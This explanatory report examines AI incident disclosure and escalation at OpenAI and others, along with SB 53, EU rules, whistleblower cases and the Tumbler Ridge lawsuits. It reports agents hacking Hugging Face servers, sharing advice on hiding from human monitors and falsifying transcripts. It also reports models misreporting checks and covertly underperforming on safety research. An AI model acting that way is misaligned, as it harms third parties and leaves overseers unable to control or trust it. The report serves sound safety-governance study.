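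Luck also played a part in the discovery. The alert on July 19 came from agents' activity on OpenAI's own systems, which was not part of the attack on Hugging Face. Wheatley (2026) wrote in *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'* that OpenAI knew nothing of the attack until Hugging Face informed it several weeks later. OpenAI's dated timeline contradicts this and is more believable on the sequence of events, but even by that timeline, OpenAI's staff discovered the intrusion seven days after it had ended, while following up the separate activity.

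The Medicare breach is a reason not to put too much weight on how incidents are labelled. A government portal clearly belongs to a third party, yet Australia did not hear about the breach until September. The delay could have come from noticing the breach, working out what it was or deciding whom to tell, and each would need a different remedy. Australia's prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

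### How a misalignment case becomes public

On September 16, OpenAI set out a procedure in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. The hypothetical tester from earlier, who has found transcripts in which a model reports checks it never ran, could now use this procedure.

The tester can flag the case directly, because any employee may do so without showing that anyone broke a rule. This closes much of the gap in the older channels, although OpenAI's January *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) had already given "AI Safety Concern" its own category. The policy's examples include unsafe model outputs, and OpenAI promises to acknowledge a concern within two business days and give an update within 30 days, according to AIWI. But the policy covers reports within the company, while the September framework covers reports to people outside it.

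Safety and alignment teams then review the case and put it on one of three tracks, according to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026). OpenAI aims to publish cases that are ready for disclosure within six business days, and those that need a minor investigation within 12. Larger investigations take longer, and OpenAI expects to use that track mainly for complicated cases that involve third parties. The company may publish a first notice before it finishes investigating. On any track, it may delay the details for security, to meet legal obligations, or to let someone fix a flaw first.

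OpenAI says it favors disclosing an incident even when it is unsure how much the incident matters. It also says it wants to develop more objective criteria with other companies, researchers and regulators, which implies that its current criteria depend on judgment. If the reviewers decide against publishing the tester's transcripts, the tester can appeal to senior leadership.

Everyone in this chain works for OpenAI, which is normal for a voluntary scheme, and the tester can at least take the matter further after a refusal. But the time limit starts only when someone flags a case. The on-call staff in June had found an explanation that satisfied them, and people in that position have little reason to fill in another form.

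The slowest track is also a poor fit for the events that led to the framework. The wiki and Hugging Face incidents both involved third parties, who benefit most from early notice. There is good reason to take longer over such cases, since publishing too soon can expose a weakness that an attacker could use. But an email in June would have helped the wiki's moderators, who can't be expected to read OpenAI's research pages.

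OpenAI is adding a matching internal procedure for escalation. It wrote in its technical report that agents' behavior does not always "fit neatly within traditional safety or security incident categories". The new protocol will define which behaviors staff must escalate and how urgently, which teams must take part, and who can pause a test or decide to notify outsiders. Unauthorized coordination between agents is one of the planned triggers. Under that rule, the responders would have had to escalate their June 27 findings further, whatever they thought of them, so this change is more useful than a general instruction to be vigilant.

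### The cases published so far

OpenAI released six cases along with the framework. In one, models in training tried to conceal mistakes and invented missing historical data, which is close to what the tester saw. In another, an unreleased model's summaries of its own work included instructions to its future self, such as to ignore messages from the developer. OpenAI found 27 such summaries.

OpenAI said it had observed the six incidents over the previous six months, but Fried and Sabin date the earliest to October 2025. Both can be true if staff found the older cases months later by searching old records, as they did for the Hugging Face investigation.

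Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) reported that OpenAI had disclosed 19 incidents by October 16, most of them from May or June. OpenAI's models could have behaved worse in those months, or staff could have searched those months hardest because they led up to July. The rising count may mean the reporting framework is working, since it is bringing out incidents that had already happened. A lack of published incidents isn't evidence that a company is safer.

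Anthropic and Meta said in the weeks after the July attack that their models had also hacked real systems during pre-release testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The timing suggests that one company's disclosure can lead others to make their own. It may have prompted Anthropic and Meta to search their records, or to publish something they already knew. Kai Chen, who leads research on OpenAI's alignment team, told Axios that the industry has no shared framework with explicit standards for disclosure.

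### What the law requires companies to report

California and the European Union require some reports, mostly about harm that has already occurred or serious security failures. California's SB 53 requires a developer to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

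Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident involve actual harm, such as a death or injury after a developer loses control of a model. The fourth, the most relevant to misalignment, covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. It applies only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

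The agents on the German wiki were swapping advice on how to hide from human monitors, which arguably meets the first part of the definition. The company is the first to judge whether this showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe, much as the September product team judged whether its own update was significant. If OpenAI saw the wiki as another example of a known behavior, it probably decided that the risk was not materially greater. The reports are exempt from public-records requests, so outsiders can't look up what OpenAI decided. From 2027 the state will publish an anonymized annual summary.

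The EU Code of Practice has shorter deadlines, which run from when the company becomes aware that its model was involved. A company has two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The Hugging Face incident looks like a serious cybersecurity breach. OpenAI recognized its model's involvement on July 20, so the deadline would have been July 25, even though its staff had seen the agents' message board in May. A company that takes longer to realize its model was involved therefore gets a later deadline.

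The scope of the European rules is also a problem, because they are built around models on the market, and the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI does sell, played a smaller part. If only the prototype had been involved, OpenAI would have had more room to argue that the rules did not apply.

| Route | What qualifies | Who hears | Time limit |
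|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's security procedure, as used for Hugging Face | A breach | The affected company, then the public | None published; one and two days in this case |
| SB 53 | A critical safety incident | California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in danger |
| EU Code of Practice | A serious incident | The EU's AI Office and national authorities | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
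| OpenAI's misalignment framework | Misalignment that its reviewers decide to disclose | The public | 6 or 12 business days, longer for complex cases |
| OpenAI's raising-concerns policy | An employee's safety concern | Experts, senior leaders and possibly a board committee | Reply in 2 business days, update within 30 days |

The Next Web concluded that the wiki fits none of the European categories cleanly, and that OpenAI had therefore found a gap in the law as well as in its own rules. A voluntary framework can fill this gap only at companies that choose to fill it. Fortune (2026) reported that Alex Bores, a New York State Assembly member who has campaigned on AI regulation, asked whether OpenAI had stonewalled Congress about the wiki while answering the European Union, and whether this proved the need for mandatory rules.

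One problem with mandatory reporting is that a company's candor can be used against it. California sued OpenAI on November 16, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times. OpenAI's own report includes a dated entry for an alert that staff decided not to act on, which a plaintiff would obviously want to read, and other companies' lawyers will have noticed. Aviation regulators have long tried to deal with this problem by protecting people who report their own errors. SB 53 and the Code offer AI companies little such protection beyond confidentiality.

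### When an AI system decides what people see

Any reporting rule depends on someone noticing the behavior, and companies are handing more of that work to AI. OpenAI was already using GPT-5.4 Thinking to check the sessions of coding agents that its staff used. The model read the full record of each session, including the agent's reasoning, and gave it a severity level within 30 minutes of the session's end. If something looked wrong, it alerted the safety and security teams, according to AI News.

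The monitor is doing triage, since a person will probably never read the sessions it rates as harmless, and it screens more sessions than any team could. One advantage over the people it replaces is that boredom and worry about annoying the product team don't affect its ratings. Another is that it can record a rating for every session, whereas a tester who dismisses an odd transcript leaves no record, so a company can later check what the monitor passed over.

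OpenAI says the wider monitoring it introduced after the attack would have caught the relevant activity and paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This may well be true, but OpenAI made the estimate after it knew what to look for, and people still have to act on an alert. A security tool did alert people on June 27.

The more important change may be in what staff do after an alert. In June, the test continued unless they saw a reason to stop it. Under the rules OpenAI adopted in August, they are expected to pause after a severe alert unless they can quickly show that it was false. This puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue, as NASA normally did, though not on the night before Challenger flew. Much depends on what counts as a false alarm. A tired responder could call an alert like June's false, even though it was accurate. The agents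 really had scanned the network, and staff dismissed the alert because they thought they knew why.

Monitors also depend on the accuracy of the record. METR found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, though always on a small scale. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its monitors use. METR's three outside reviewers had too much to read, so they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, which METR called often unreliable.

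In November, OpenAI reported a different kind of failure in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026). Staff had seen GPT-6 Astra abandon working solutions and invent obstacles when they gave it safety research to do. On matched coding tasks, the model completed about 10% of the graded items when OpenAI presented the work as safety research and about 16% when OpenAI presented it as research on making models more capable. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap. The monitors mostly failed to detect the underperformance.

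The drop in performance accompanied the model's ethical doubts. Some of the tasks involved teaching models to evade monitors, and OpenAI thinks openly refusing many of these would arguably have been right. Instead, the model did worse work without telling anyone. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, and OpenAI did not find the exact cause.

OpenAI's monitors looked for both deception and sabotage. They can flag an agent that breaks into a server, but a model that gives up too early leaves a transcript much like an honest failure, so a monitor that reads one session at a time may have nothing to flag. OpenAI could measure the problem because staff had a suspicion and then compared many similar tasks that described the work differently. The hypothetical tester, who thinks the false reports come more often when a task mentions grading, would need the same kind of comparison, and someone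 would have to agree that the hunch was worth the time.

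## Whistleblower accounts and the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits

OpenAI published much of what outsiders know about its agents' behavior in 2026. Other evidence of lost warnings comes from people who took a concern outside their company, to a reporter, a regulator or a court. They can describe conversations that a company would leave out of a post-mortem. But they may have seen only part of a decision, and some have a grievance or a lawsuit that depends on their version of events.

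### The GPT-4 test in India

In 2022, Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India as part of a new version of its search engine, Bing. OpenAI had not yet released the model, and the two companies' joint safety board had not approved it. Two members of the US Congress, Warren and Trahan (2024), described the test in a letter to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and asked him to list every time a product had bypassed the company's safety procedures.

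The claim had become public that June through Daniel Kokotajlo, a former researcher in OpenAI's governance division. He helped organize an open letter in which 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained that confidentiality agreements kept them from discussing risks. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024) found that the group gave few details. Kokotajlo's only specific complaint in The New York Times was that "some employees believed" Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 without proper testing, and Microsoft denied it.

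Microsoft later withdrew its denial. In the first week, anyone comparing the claim, a single hedged sentence, with Microsoft's flat denial would probably have believed Microsoft. The confidentiality agreements may also explain why the claim gave so little detail.

The reversal confirms that the test went ahead without the board's approval, but doesn't explain why. Someone at Microsoft may have decided that a limited test was outside the scope of the board's review, or the people running the test may not have escalated it to the board. Either way, a model reached users before the formal review that was supposed to come first.

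### Testimony about OpenAI's safety board

A similar claim came up in court in the spring of 2026. Elon Musk, an early investor in OpenAI who now has his own AI company, had sued OpenAI for allegedly abandoning its charitable mission. In sworn video testimony, Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, said Altman had once told her that the legal department had cleared a new model to skip the internal safety board (Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*). A lawyer asked whether Altman had been telling the truth, and she answered "no".

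Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, contended that the model was GPT-4 Turbo and that Altman had released it without a safety review. He asked David Schizer, an expert on nonprofit governance, to assume this was true. According to Piedmont Exedra, Schizer replied that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. Schizer had no knowledge of what happened, and Musk's side was paying him $1,500 an hour.

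Tasha McCauley, one of the directors who voted to fire Altman in November 2023, testified that the board had come to doubt what he told it. According to a court report reposted by Sarkari Forms, she said Altman wrongly cited legal advice to exempt GPT-4 Turbo from the safety board "before its launch in India". This seems to merge two episodes, because the Indian test involved GPT-4 in 2022 and OpenAI didn't announce GPT-4 Turbo until late 2023. The reporter or McCauley may have mixed them up, so the trial transcript would be a better source for what she said.

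Murati's testimony is the strongest of the three accounts because she described, under penalty of perjury, a conversation she took part in. But she runs a competing AI company, and McCauley has reason to defend her own vote against Altman. OpenAI argued that Musk's suit was mainly an attempt to undermine a competitor, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk*. That may well explain why Musk sued, but it doesn't rebut Murati's testimony. The trial was also poorly suited to establishing what review the model had received, because the judge had told lawyers that it was "not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence", as ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* reported.

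If Murati is right, Altman treated a model as outside the scope of safety review based on legal advice that didn't exist. Executives rarely check such claims because they have little reason to ask the lawyers themselves. OpenAI's directors were even less likely to find out, since they depended on Altman and his colleagues for information.

### Reports about products already in use

Shane Jones, an engineer at Microsoft, complained in 2024 that the company's image generator, Copilot Designer, could produce violent and sexual pictures. He raised the problem inside the company first, then wrote to the Federal Trade Commission and to US senators. Microsoft said it encouraged employees to use its internal channels for investigating such problems, and Jones said he had already used them.

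Microsoft kept the product on the market but later changed some of its safety features. Jones's case best fits the outcome in which someone escalates a concern and someone else decides that it doesn't require action. The public record doesn't show whether a review group with a written mandate considered his report and accepted the risk. If one did, this was not a case of screening. The later changes suggest that he had found something worth fixing, though Microsoft may have been responding to the publicity.

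At Meta, the dispute was over whether staff could look for a problem at all. Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, who had both researched the company's virtual-reality products, testified to a US Senate subcommittee in September 2025. They alleged that Meta's lawyers had restricted research that might show harm to children. Sattizahn described an interview in Germany in which a teenager told researchers that adults had sexually propositioned his younger brother in virtual reality. He said Meta then ordered the researchers to delete the evidence.

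Meta said its critics had stitched a few examples together into a false narrative, and that since 2022 it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues, including young people's safety. Both sides could be right, because a count of approved studies doesn't show how many proposals the lawyers rejected, or which questions they removed from the ones they approved.

If the allegations are true, they cover two of the four outcomes. A harm that researchers aren't allowed to ask about will probably never be noticed, and deleting a recording stops a concern that someone has already noticed. The lawyers may not have thought of these as decisions about risk. A company that expects lawsuits has a reason to avoid creating documents that could be used against it, such as a study of harm to children.

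### Twenty-two cases

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) has found more than 70 cases like these involving AI safety or large technology companies. It has published 22 of them, six named and 16 anonymous. The table shows the named cases and the reporting route AIWI gives for each.

| Whistleblower | Company | Concern | Route | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jack Poulson | Google | A censored search engine for China | Internal, then external | Google ended the project |
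| Timnit Gebru | Google | Executives blocked her research on the risks of language models | Internal, then external | An inquiry from Congress and changes to Google's ethics work |
| Lukasz Krupski | Tesla | Product safety, including the Autopilot driving feature | Internal, then external | His reports contributed to a recall of 2 million vehicles |
| Shane Jones | Microsoft | Violent and sexual images | Internal, then external | Microsoft changed the product |
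| Frances Haugen | Facebook | Algorithms that spread harmful content | External | Her testimony influenced British and European law |
| Daniel Kokotajlo and other signatories | OpenAI and Google DeepMind | Limits on what staff could say about AI risks | External | Public scrutiny of exit agreements |

AIWI reports that most of the named insiders raised their concerns internally first, and its own entries show that four of the six did. AIWI's *What Happens When AI Insiders Speak Up?* omits the "most" and states that "internal channels were attempted first" across the six cases. Four of six still counts against the idea that whistleblowers go straight to the press. Poulson, for example, spent about a month asking for an explanation inside Google before he resigned.

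Gebru's case is unusual because a review stopped her research, whereas most of the others complained that a review had failed to stop a product. Her manager had approved the paper before executives blocked it. She says Google fired her, while Google said she had resigned.

AIWI also found that all six cases had some effect on the company, but it counts public scrutiny as an effect and was looking for cases that had already become known. People whose complaints changed nothing and attracted no attention would be hard to find. AIWI invited the whistleblowers to review what it had written about them but did not ask the companies for their side.

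The anonymous cases date from March 2025 to February 2026, and all reached the public through journalists. Six concern OpenAI and five concern xAI. In one xAI case, more than 30 current and former workers who labeled data for the company said its chatbot, Grok, had produced child sexual abuse material when users asked for it. AIWI adds that xAI's safety team had raised concerns internally and that nobody acted on them.

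AIWI concludes that in every anonymous case, internal channels were missing, inadequate, or part of the problem. That goes beyond its evidence, which comes from public sources. An anonymous person quoted in a news story often doesn't say whether they tried a hotline first. Some of the 16 cases also have little to do with safety reviews, such as a complaint that a large data-center project had fallen behind what was announced.

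### What staff at Anthropic and OpenAI fear

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published on November 24, reported on debates inside the two companies. More than two dozen sources described unreleased models that were far more powerful than the public ones and hard or impossible to control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believed these models could be released safely. Some thought researchers could fix the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Employees also feared that executives would choose profit over safety, and several thought executives did not realize how serious the risks had become.

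OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back even if that had downsides, and that it had delayed early training of a recent model to improve security.

Mills had two dozen sources, so it's unlikely that they all came from one unhappy team. But they mostly described a general fear and a prediction about what executives would do. Her report doesn't trace a particular warning from a tester to a manager, so it can't be assigned to any of the four outcomes.

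Staff who have spoken by name disagree with part of this account. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September and wrote that many executives and senior researchers express fear in private but choose sensible-sounding phrases for the press, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed with him. Fortune (2026) quoted a researcher who said that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". If that is right, company leaders already know about the risk, and better ways to escalate concerns would change little. The companies would be accepting the risk, perhaps because they expect a less careful competitor to go ahead anyway.

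Both descriptions could be accurate. A chief executive can worry about AI in general without knowing what last week's tests found, just as NASA's senior officials knew about the O-ring problem without knowing how serious it was.

Mills reports that some staff at AI companies want to keep the most powerful models internal instead of releasing them. The firmest requirements in published frameworks and laws apply when a model is released, so a company that never released a model could have fewer fixed points at which it had to review it. Anthropic told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

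### The decision about a user in Tumbler Ridge

The most detailed public dispute about a lost warning at an AI company concerns a ChatGPT user in British Columbia who described scenarios of gun violence over several days in June 2025. OpenAI's automated systems flagged the account for "gun violence activity and planning", according to one of the lawsuits covered in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026).

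About a dozen employees discussed what to do. Some thought the messages pointed to real violence and urged senior management to contact the Canadian police, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, which summarizes a Wall Street Journal report. OpenAI banned the account but did not contact the police. The user then opened a second account, which OpenAI says it learned about only after the shooting.

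On February 10, 2026, the user, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar, killed her mother and 11-year-old half-brother, according to the authorities. She then killed five students and a staff member at a school in Tumbler Ridge before killing herself. About two dozen other people were injured. OpenAI contacted the police after learning of the attack.

In April, Altman wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the authorities. David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, called the apology necessary but "grossly insufficient" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town where OpenAI failed to alert police*).

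### What "imminent and credible" leaves out

OpenAI said the account had not met its bar for a referral, which required a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others". The rule required both that the person might really cause such harm and that it could happen soon.

A company has good reasons for a demanding rule about when to report users to the police. People write violent stories, vent and ask morbid questions, and a police visit can be dangerous for someone who is mentally ill. If one in 100,000 of ChatGPT's roughly 500 million weekly users at the time wrote something violent enough to alarm a reviewer, that would be 5,000 people a week. If one in 1,000 of those was planning an attack, reporting them all would send the police 5,000 reports, only five of them about someone planning an attack. Both rates are invented, but any realistic rates would give the police many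 more false alarms than real plans.

Imminence is the harder condition to judge from a chat log, because someone planning an attack may not mention a date or may not have chosen one. In this case, the shooting came eight months after the flag, so a reviewer who judged in June that no attack was imminent would have been correct. The rule did not clearly cover a threat that was serious but not urgent.

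This could also reconcile much of the two sides' accounts. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's investigators found that the conversations "posed a credible threat of gun violence against real people". OpenAI could accept this allegation and still say that its threshold had not been met, because a credible threat meets only half of the test.

### Who overruled the investigators

On September 2, 2026, people who had been at the school, including students, teachers and the principal, filed 30 complaints against OpenAI and Altman in a San Francisco federal court. Families of seven victims had already sued in April. According to the new complaints, the investigators recommended alerting the police, and the company's global affairs team overruled them. The allegation about that team was new. The team handles public relations and politics under Chris Lehane, a former political strategist, who is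 not a defendant.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said it was "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved in the original decision. He said that the investigators and the legal department report to him, not to Lehane, and that political and public-relations factors played no part.

| Question | What the plaintiffs allege | OpenAI's response | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
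| Did investigators recommend telling the police? | Yes, after finding a credible threat | Kwon's statement to Bond doesn't say | Their written recommendation |
| Who decided against it? | Lehane or someone under him, and Altman ratified it | Lehane was not involved; Kwon names nobody else | Messages or a decision log from June 2025 |
| Why? | Concern for the company's image | The case did not meet the referral standard | The reasons that staff recorded at the time |

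One of the complaints makes its claim about Lehane "on information and belief", a phrase lawyers use for something their client believes but doesn't know firsthand. The plaintiffs were at the school and could not have witnessed a meeting at OpenAI, so the allegation must come from someone else or from inference. Kwon is in a position to know, but he is defending his own department in a lawsuit. His denial is somewhat more credible because it is specific enough that a few emails could prove it wrong.

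News reports also leave open who decided against a referral. The Decoder writes that management did. Quiroz-Gutierrez writes that the dozen staff debated it and decided against it themselves. Both were summarizing the same Wall Street Journal report. The difference matters because staff who persuade themselves not to make a referral have a different problem from staff whose managers overrule them.

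British Columbia filed its own suit against OpenAI in California later in September. The province's attorney general, Niki Sharma, said OpenAI had refused to give the government the shooter's chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*). Without the messages, outsiders can't judge whether the threat was credible or imminent, so they can't tell whether the fault lay in OpenAI's rule or in how the company applied it.

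### What changed afterward

By April, OpenAI said it had strengthened its safeguards and improved how ChatGPT responds to signs of distress. A blog post from that time, two months after the shooting, still had both conditions in the rule for contacting the police, an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others". In September, Kwon added that the teams take advice from experts in mental health, behavior and law enforcement, so staff may now apply the rule differently. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026) states that the province's suit reveals that OpenAI never delivered the reforms it had promised, but this is only an allegation until a court has tested it.

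Eby wants a national standard for when AI companies must report a user to the police. Companies would no longer set their own thresholds, but their staff would still be the first to decide whether a conversation met the standard.

OpenAI was judging a person, not a model, so none of this involved the Preparedness Framework or the Safety Advisory Group. But the decision followed familiar steps: an automated system raised a flag, staff disagreed about what it meant, some escalated it, and someone decided it fell below a threshold. This is the third of the four outcomes, unless the dozen employees had a written mandate to make such decisions. If they did, it was a review that accepted the risk.

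The case also shows what can happen to a concern that almost meets a threshold. OpenAI seems to have chosen between banning the account and calling the police, and once it chose the ban, it closed the matter. A ban stops one account, but it also leaves the company unable to see what the person does next. OpenAI's reading of its safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex also depended on two conditions. When a rule requires two conditions, someone should be responsible for the cases that meet only one.

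### Channels inside the companies

In March 2024, OpenAI opened the Integrity Line, an anonymous hotline for reports about AI safety and violations of law or policy. The company told senators that its employee handbook prohibits retaliation and allows staff to report to any government agency. Its later Raising Concerns Policy sets deadlines for answering employees.

Warren and Trahan asked how many reports the hotline had received and how many of them had reached the board. Those two numbers would be more informative than any written policy because they would show how many reports were screened out before the board saw them.

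OpenAI's staff had reason to be wary, because until 2024 people leaving the company routinely had to sign a promise never to criticize it or lose the equity they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, which put about $2 million at risk, or 85% of his family's net worth. In May 2024, OpenAI announced it would stop enforcing these terms. In July, whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, that the agreements had broken federal law.

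More recently, according to an anonymous account in AIWI's collection, OpenAI's security team built a version of ChatGPT that could read internal messages, emails and documents, and used it to work out which employees had access to leaked information. Companies with valuable secrets have good reason to look for leaks, but employees who know about such a tool may wonder how anonymous the company's hotline is.

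Other companies were slower than OpenAI to publish their whistleblowing policies. Anthropic's quarterly updates to its board include unsubstantiated reports of possible violations, so a manager who dismisses a report can't keep it from the directors entirely.

### What the law protects

California's SB 53 now requires every large frontier developer to have an internal channel for anonymous reports. The company must update the person who made a report every month, and must share reports and responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. It may not punish covered employees for reporting to the state attorney general, a federal authority or someone in the company with power to investigate.

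The act covers only employees whose jobs include assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the act, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.

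The tester would probably count as a covered employee, but a few transcripts in which a model misreports its checks fall far short of a catastrophe. An engineer like Jones, who tested a product outside his own job, might not be covered. The law also would not have helped anyone at OpenAI who wanted to report the Tumbler Ridge decision, because the likely harm was too small to meet the definition. California's older whistleblower law protects employees more broadly, but mainly when they report something they believe is illegal, and much of what worries AI staff is legal.

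A 2019 EU directive requires companies with at least 50 workers to set up internal reporting channels and prohibits retaliation. Since August 2026, it has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act. The EU's AI Office has run an anonymous reporting tool since November 2025. An engineer in San Francisco could use it, but European law would probably do little to protect them from retaliation by an American employer.

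The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a US federal bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would go further than SB 53. It would protect employees and contractors who report a substantial and specific danger from AI, even if the danger violates no law, and companies could not use a contract to remove that protection. If the current Congress doesn't pass the bill before its term ends in January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

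These laws deal mainly with retaliation, but some employees stay silent because they think speaking up would change nothing. The monthly update that SB 53 requires may help those employees more, because a company can less easily ignore a concern when it has to tell the person who raised it what happened.

### Who is missing from these accounts

Whistleblower cases are a poor guide to how often companies lose warnings. Nobody calls a journalist when a manager fixes the fault an engineer reported, or when the engineer is too frightened to report it. AIWI's collection can therefore miss both the best and the worst workplaces. OpenAI appears in six of the 16 anonymous cases, which could mean that it has more problems, that its staff are more willing to talk, or that more reporters are interested in it.

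The timing of these accounts is also selective. Warren and Trahan noted in 2024 that OpenAI employees seemed to raise concerns publicly only after a product was released. By then a company has made its decision, and employees who disagreed have a reason to remember their objections as clearer than they were.

Lawsuits are also a selective source, because people sue when someone has been hurt. The Tumbler Ridge complaints describe one account that OpenAI banned without calling the police. They can't show how many other accounts its staff debated and banned in the same month, or what those users did afterward. Some of the dozen employees urged a referral, and the others presumably had reasons not to. Their reasoning may have been careless, or it may have been the same reasoning that had proved right about every earlier user.

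## How to measure what a review never sees

As an invented example, suppose a company makes 1,000 changes to its models and products in a year, 20 of which carry a serious risk. Staff screen all 1,000 and send 116 to formal review, including 18 of the 20.

A reader can calculate from the reviewers' files that about 16% of the cases in them were serious, but not what share of all serious changes reached the reviewers, because the two that didn't aren't in the files. If the company had made 36 serious changes and staff had sent on half of them, the files would contain the same 18.

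Researchers have measured this kind of gap in hospitals. *To what extent are adverse events found in patient records reported* (Christiaans-Dingelhoff, Smits and colleagues, 2011) started from a review of 5,375 patient records at 14 Dutch hospitals. Doctors and nurses had found 498 adverse events, meaning injuries caused by medical care that led to disability, death or a longer stay. The researchers searched each hospital's incident reports, informal and formal complaints, and legal claims for the same events, and found 18 of the 498, or 3.6%.

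The reporting systems at the 14 hospitals had also received 10,668 reports that year, so a safety manager would hardly have felt short of information.

The true share was probably somewhat higher than 3.6%, because the researchers had to leave out more than 1,200 reports, including anonymous ones that they couldn't match to a patient. The hospitals also hadn't designed these systems to collect every adverse event, and many such events are nobody's fault. An earlier comparison, cited in *Incident reporting systems*, found a higher share, but still only 15% of the incidents in patient charts had been reported.

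### What it costs to miss fewer

The invented company's screen catches 90% of serious changes and sends 10% of the 980 harmless ones to review. The company could adopt a stricter screen that catches 98% of serious changes but sends 30% of harmless ones to review, or it could review every change.

| | First screen | Stricter screen | No screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious changes sent to review | 18 | 19.6 | 20 |
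| Harmless changes sent to review | 98 | 294 | 980 |
| Total for the reviewers | 116 | about 314 | 1,000 |
| Serious changes missed | 2 | 0.4 | 0 |

The stricter screen misses fewer than one serious change a year on average, but it nearly triples the reviewers' work. They would do 198 more reviews to catch 1.6 more serious changes, or about 124 extra reviews for each one. That is too much work if the worst a missed change could do is annoy some customers, but it seems worthwhile if a missed change could let a company's agents break into someone else's servers.

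The best argument for screening is that reviewers do worse work when they have too much of it. Suppose the reviewers have 1,000 hours a year. They can spend about 8.6 hours on each case if the screen sends them 116, but only 3.2 hours if a stricter screen sends them 314. If they recognize 95% of serious risks in the longer reviews and 75% in the shorter ones, they will recognize about 17 with the first screen and 15 with the stricter one, so the stricter screen would make the company less safe.

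People who monitor released models have the same problem. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) lists "data overload" and the need to keep both false alarms and misses low among their challenges. A company can sometimes reduce both kinds of error by asking better questions, as Microsoft tries to do by asking its product teams for facts instead of risk ratings.

All of this depends on knowing that the first screen catches 90% and the second 98%. No major AI developer has published a catch rate for its own screening, so an executive who defends a light screen as efficient is usually guessing how much it misses.

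### Checking a sample of the dropped cases

The most direct way to find out what a screen misses is to properly review a random sample of the cases that staff screened out. If auditors examined 300 of 9,000 such cases and found nothing serious, that would suggest the screen works.

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, gave surgeons a simple rule for this situation. If a complication has not occurred in *n* patients, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its rate is about 3 divided by *n*, as long as *n* is above 30. For the auditors' sample:

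3 ÷ 300 = 1%, and 1% of 9,000 = 90

The 9,000 cases could therefore still include 90 serious ones. The rule works because, if 1% of the cases were serious, a random sample of 300 would contain none only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05).

Ninety is an upper bound, and the true number could be zero. But finding no serious cases in a sample of 300 is weak reassurance. If staff miss serious cases at the same rate as the first screen, which left 2 among 884, about 20 of the 9,000 would be serious, and a sample of 300 would include none of them about half the time. To lower the upper bound to about 9, auditors would have to examine about 3,000 cases and find no serious ones.

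Auditors can get more from their time by sampling more heavily where they expect trouble, such as among cases just below a threshold or in teams that never escalate anything. They should still pick some cases at random, because otherwise they will learn only about the places they already suspected.

The calculation also assumes that auditors recognize every serious case they see. If they recognize only two thirds, the ceiling rises from 90 to 135. They would probably do worse if they read only a team's one-line summary, since the summary may have left out the problem.

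Auditors also can't sample a case that nobody wrote down. If a tester blames a strange transcript on bad prompts and moves on without recording it, it won't be among the 9,000.

### Comparing two ways of finding trouble

A company can estimate how many cases nobody recorded by comparing two separate ways of finding cases. It probably has two, reports from people and automated monitoring. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people reported 38.3% of incidents and automated monitors reported the rest.

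Suppose that in one quarter a company's monitoring finds 40 cases of misalignment, staff reports find 30, and 12 cases appear in both. Staff therefore found 12 of the 40 cases that monitoring found, or 30%. If they find 30% of all cases, their 30 reports imply a total of 100:

40 × 30 ÷ 12 = 100

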